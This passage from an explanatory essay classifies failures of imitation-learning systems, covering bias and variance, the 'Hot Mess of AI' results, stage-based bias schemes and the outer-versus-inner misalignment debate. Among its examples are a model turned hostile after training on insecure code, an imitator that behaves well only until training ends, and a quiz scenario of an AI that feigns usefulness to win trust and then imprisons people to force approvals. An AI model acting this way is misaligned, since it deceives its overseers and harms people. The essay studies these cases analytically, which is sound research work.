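The first two robots fail equally often but need different fixes. Always taking the most common action eliminates the random slips but not the failures on cups with handles. This is the earlier distinction between random and systematic error, applied to the learner instead of its teachers. The two distinctions usually match, because a policy that copies how often its teachers take each action turns their scattered slips into variance in its own behavior and their shared mistakes mostly into bias.

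The last two rows show the limits of the method. Taking the most common action turns the third robot into the fourth, which removes the variance, but the robot still gets 10 cups in 100 wrong. Neither row suggests adding a sensor that detects cracks.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

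One of their experiments tested imitation learning with a perfect teacher. They trained networks of various sizes to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network follow its own predictions. Errors became more incoherent with each step. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to stay on course. The cloned racing kart had similar trouble staying on course.

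Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias didn't change. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for a system acting in the world, which usually can't take an action back and try again.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of capable AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to flawed demonstrations, because the researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification. They divide bias into a part that comes from a wrong training objective and a part that comes from the model's departure from that objective. Systematic mistakes by demonstrators belong to the first part, which the researchers worry will come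 to dominate as models improve.

Variance can also have a consistent cause. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on insecure code. If the rate were the same for every question, this method would attribute 80% of the error to variance. Yet similar misalignment seems to come partly from a "toxic persona" that bad training strengthens, and resampling the answer wouldn't remove the persona.

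### Where a failure starts and where it shows

Life-cycle schemes sort failures by the step of development at which something went wrong. Suresh and Guttag's framework for harms in machine learning lists seven sources, and most have a counterpart in imitation:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example from imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately record a flawed world | Most drivers roll through stop signs |
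| Representation bias | Some situations are scarce in the data | No laps show how to get back from the edge of the track |
| Measurement bias | The recorded features are poor stand-ins for what matters | Camera images don't show cracks |
| Aggregation bias | One model blends groups that differ | Half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice makes a problem worse | Taking the most common action when most staff are wrong |
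| Evaluation bias | The test doesn't reflect real use | Choosing a robot policy by how well it predicts recordings |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it wasn't built for | Putting an imitator of ordinary people in charge of something vast |

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks gathered from published frameworks, divides risks more simply, by whether they occur before deployment, after deployment or at some other or unspecified time. Nearly all the failures here would count as occurring after deployment, since that is when the cup fills with water or the car rolls through the junction. An engineer also needs to know where a failure started, which this division doesn't record.

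A car's rolling stop could originate at almost any step of development. In the *design* step, the company chooses whose driving the car imitates, and typical owners roll through stop signs. The company also chooses the inputs. A driver may lean forward to see past a parked van and then roll on safely, but fixed cameras would record only a driver rolling past a blocked view. The company chooses the loss function too, and squared error may average full stops and fast rolls into slow rolls.

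*Training* can make things worse. Suppose 0.5% of recorded stops are complete, and a reviewer who prefers smooth driving throws out half of those and none of the rolling stops. The share of complete stops falls to about 0.25%, and the network may treat the few that remain as noise. Filtering can also introduce a fault that no demonstrator had. Bao and colleagues describe how developers drop examples on which human raters disagree, which teaches a model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

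In *deployment*, the car may drive in a country where drivers do stop completely, and its rolling stops will stand out more. Its own driving may also end up in the next training set. If half of the new clips come from self-driving cars that never stop completely, and the rest resemble the old filtered set, the share of complete stops halves again to about 0.13%.

Faults that start early can take a long time to show. Amazon's engineers took several months to notice the problem with their résumé tool. Rudner and Toner argue that decision-makers should worry most about faults like this that don't appear in tests, because engineers usually catch the more blatant ones before release.

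Tracing a failure to its origin identifies who could have prevented it, and it is the only one of these approaches that separates the choice of inputs from the choice of demonstrators. But the origin isn't always the best place to fix the failure. Even if the rolling stop starts with the drivers, the quickest fix may be a separate program that prevents the car from passing a stop sign without stopping.

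### The cases side by side

The table classifies one typical failure for each case, but a case can contain others. For example, a model that imitates people can also inherit their honest mistakes, which belong in the same category as the myths.

| Failure | Gap between specifications | Wrong signal or wrong lesson | Training-stage scheme | Two outer and five inner kinds | Bias or variance | Starts with |
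|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot copies clumsy operators | Ideal and design | Signal | Not covered | Volition-based | Variance for slips, bias for shared mistakes | Choice of demonstrators |
| Car rolls through stop signs | Ideal and design, if the aim is lawful driving | Signal | Not covered | Volition-based | Mostly bias | Choice of demonstrators |
| Language model repeats a myth | Ideal and design | Signal | Human failings | Volition-based | Mostly bias | Collection of text |
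| Robot can't see cracks | Disputed | Neither fits well | Not covered | No good place | Both | Choice of inputs |
| Insecure-code model turns hostile | Design and revealed | Disputed | Human vices | Overfit or perfect-correlate | Counted mostly as variance | Pairing of requests and answers |
| System infers that a tempted worker wants doughnuts | Ideal and design | Signal | Not covered | Volition-based | Bias | Assumption about how people choose |
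| Advanced imitator behaves well only until training ends | Design and revealed | Lesson | No good place | Precocious | Bias, once it shows | Fitting |

The schemes mostly agree when demonstrators make ordinary mistakes, provided that the recordings count as part of the objective. Someone who uses "objective" to mean only the formula will say that the objective was sound and the data were flawed. This is largely a difference in wording, but it can lead people to overlook a fix. When the staff's mistakes are random, the company can either find more careful staff or keep the same recordings and change the formula to favour the most common action.

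Missing inputs cause a deeper disagreement about classification. The staff handled every cup correctly, so the training signal wasn't wrong in the usual sense. The robot didn't learn the wrong lesson either, because nothing it could see would have supported a better one. One might say that the robot's design differs from the ideal, since the designers chose a camera that can't show cracks, or that the design was to do what the staff do and the robot's behaviour departs from it. Only the second description suggests retraining, which would be useless with the same camera.

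The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a test for difficult cases, stated in terms of reinforcement learning. The test is based on how much of the training signal would have to change to prevent the failure. A failure is outer if correcting a few examples would prevent it, and inner if the system's built-in tendencies are so strong that hardly any change would help. The test works for the staff who put one cup in ten the wrong way up. For the cracked cups, there are no wrong actions to correct, so the failure looks like an inner one, although the fault is in the choice of camera.

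The dispute over the hostile model is different because the training signal and what the model learned from it were both partly wrong, and repairs aimed at each have worked on models with this problem. Correcting half of the bad medical answers in a training set roughly halved the rate of misconduct. Inoculation prompting stopped much of the misconduct from spreading even though it left every bad answer in place. A developer who had to classify the failure as only one type might never try the repair suited to the other.

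### Is the outer and inner split worth keeping?

More than ten full-time alignment researchers answered an informal quiz about an AI that writes changes to software. During training, people correctly judge whether each change is useful. After deployment, the AI imprisons people and forces them to approve worthless changes. A majority called this outer misalignment. In another version, the AI had been planning this all along and wrote useful changes only to win trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. The second version only adds detail to the first, so the first can't be clearly outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner.

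Published definitions also conflict. Shah and colleagues classify bad generalisation from a correct signal as an inner failure. The post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer one. By that definition, the agent that followed the anti-expert had an outer failure, and the lack of variety among its partners was a flaw in what the developers asked for.

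Alex Turner has a more basic objection to the split between inner and outer alignment, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023). The split suggests a plan in which we capture what we want very precisely in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

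Results from imitation learning support this. Large models that learned from a small model's faulty labels beat their teacher because training stopped before they reached the policy that scored best on those labels, so a wrong objective gave a fairly good result. Inoculation prompting trains a model to reproduce flawed answers, yet the model behaves better elsewhere. Neither method needed a loss function that captured what people want, or a model with the goal of minimizing its loss.

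The best defence of the split is that it guides repair. If the training signal was bad, the repair is to change the people or process that produced it. If the signal was good and the system still fails, the repair is to widen the range of training situations or change how the system generalises. This version of the split considers only the signals people gave, so it avoids arguments about what they would have done in situations that never came up in training. But it still requires a standard for what counts as a good signal. For example, confident, correct answers about birthdays are accurate, but they can teach a model that doesn't know the dates to make them up, so whether they count as good depends on whether the standard is accuracy or the effect on the model.

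The post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests settling such questions by having the designers agree in advance on what the reward function must handle and what they leave to the training process. For imitation, a company could make one team responsible for the demonstrators, another for the inputs and a third for fitting the model. A failure that no team is responsible for, such as hostility in conversations that nobody demonstrated, would then at least show up as a gap in the plan.

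A team can also find out which part failed without settling the terminology. It can ask a careful person to operate the kitchen robot remotely, seeing only what its camera sees. If that person also puts cracked cups on the rack, the inputs are at fault, and no new demonstrators or extra training will help. If the person does well, the team should check the recordings for mistakes and, if it finds none, examine the fitting. The equivalent test for a chatbot is to have the writers answer without looking anything up, although they will know different facts from the model. These tests cover only situations the team thinks to try, so a team checking a coding model would be unlikely to test how it replies to someone who is bored.
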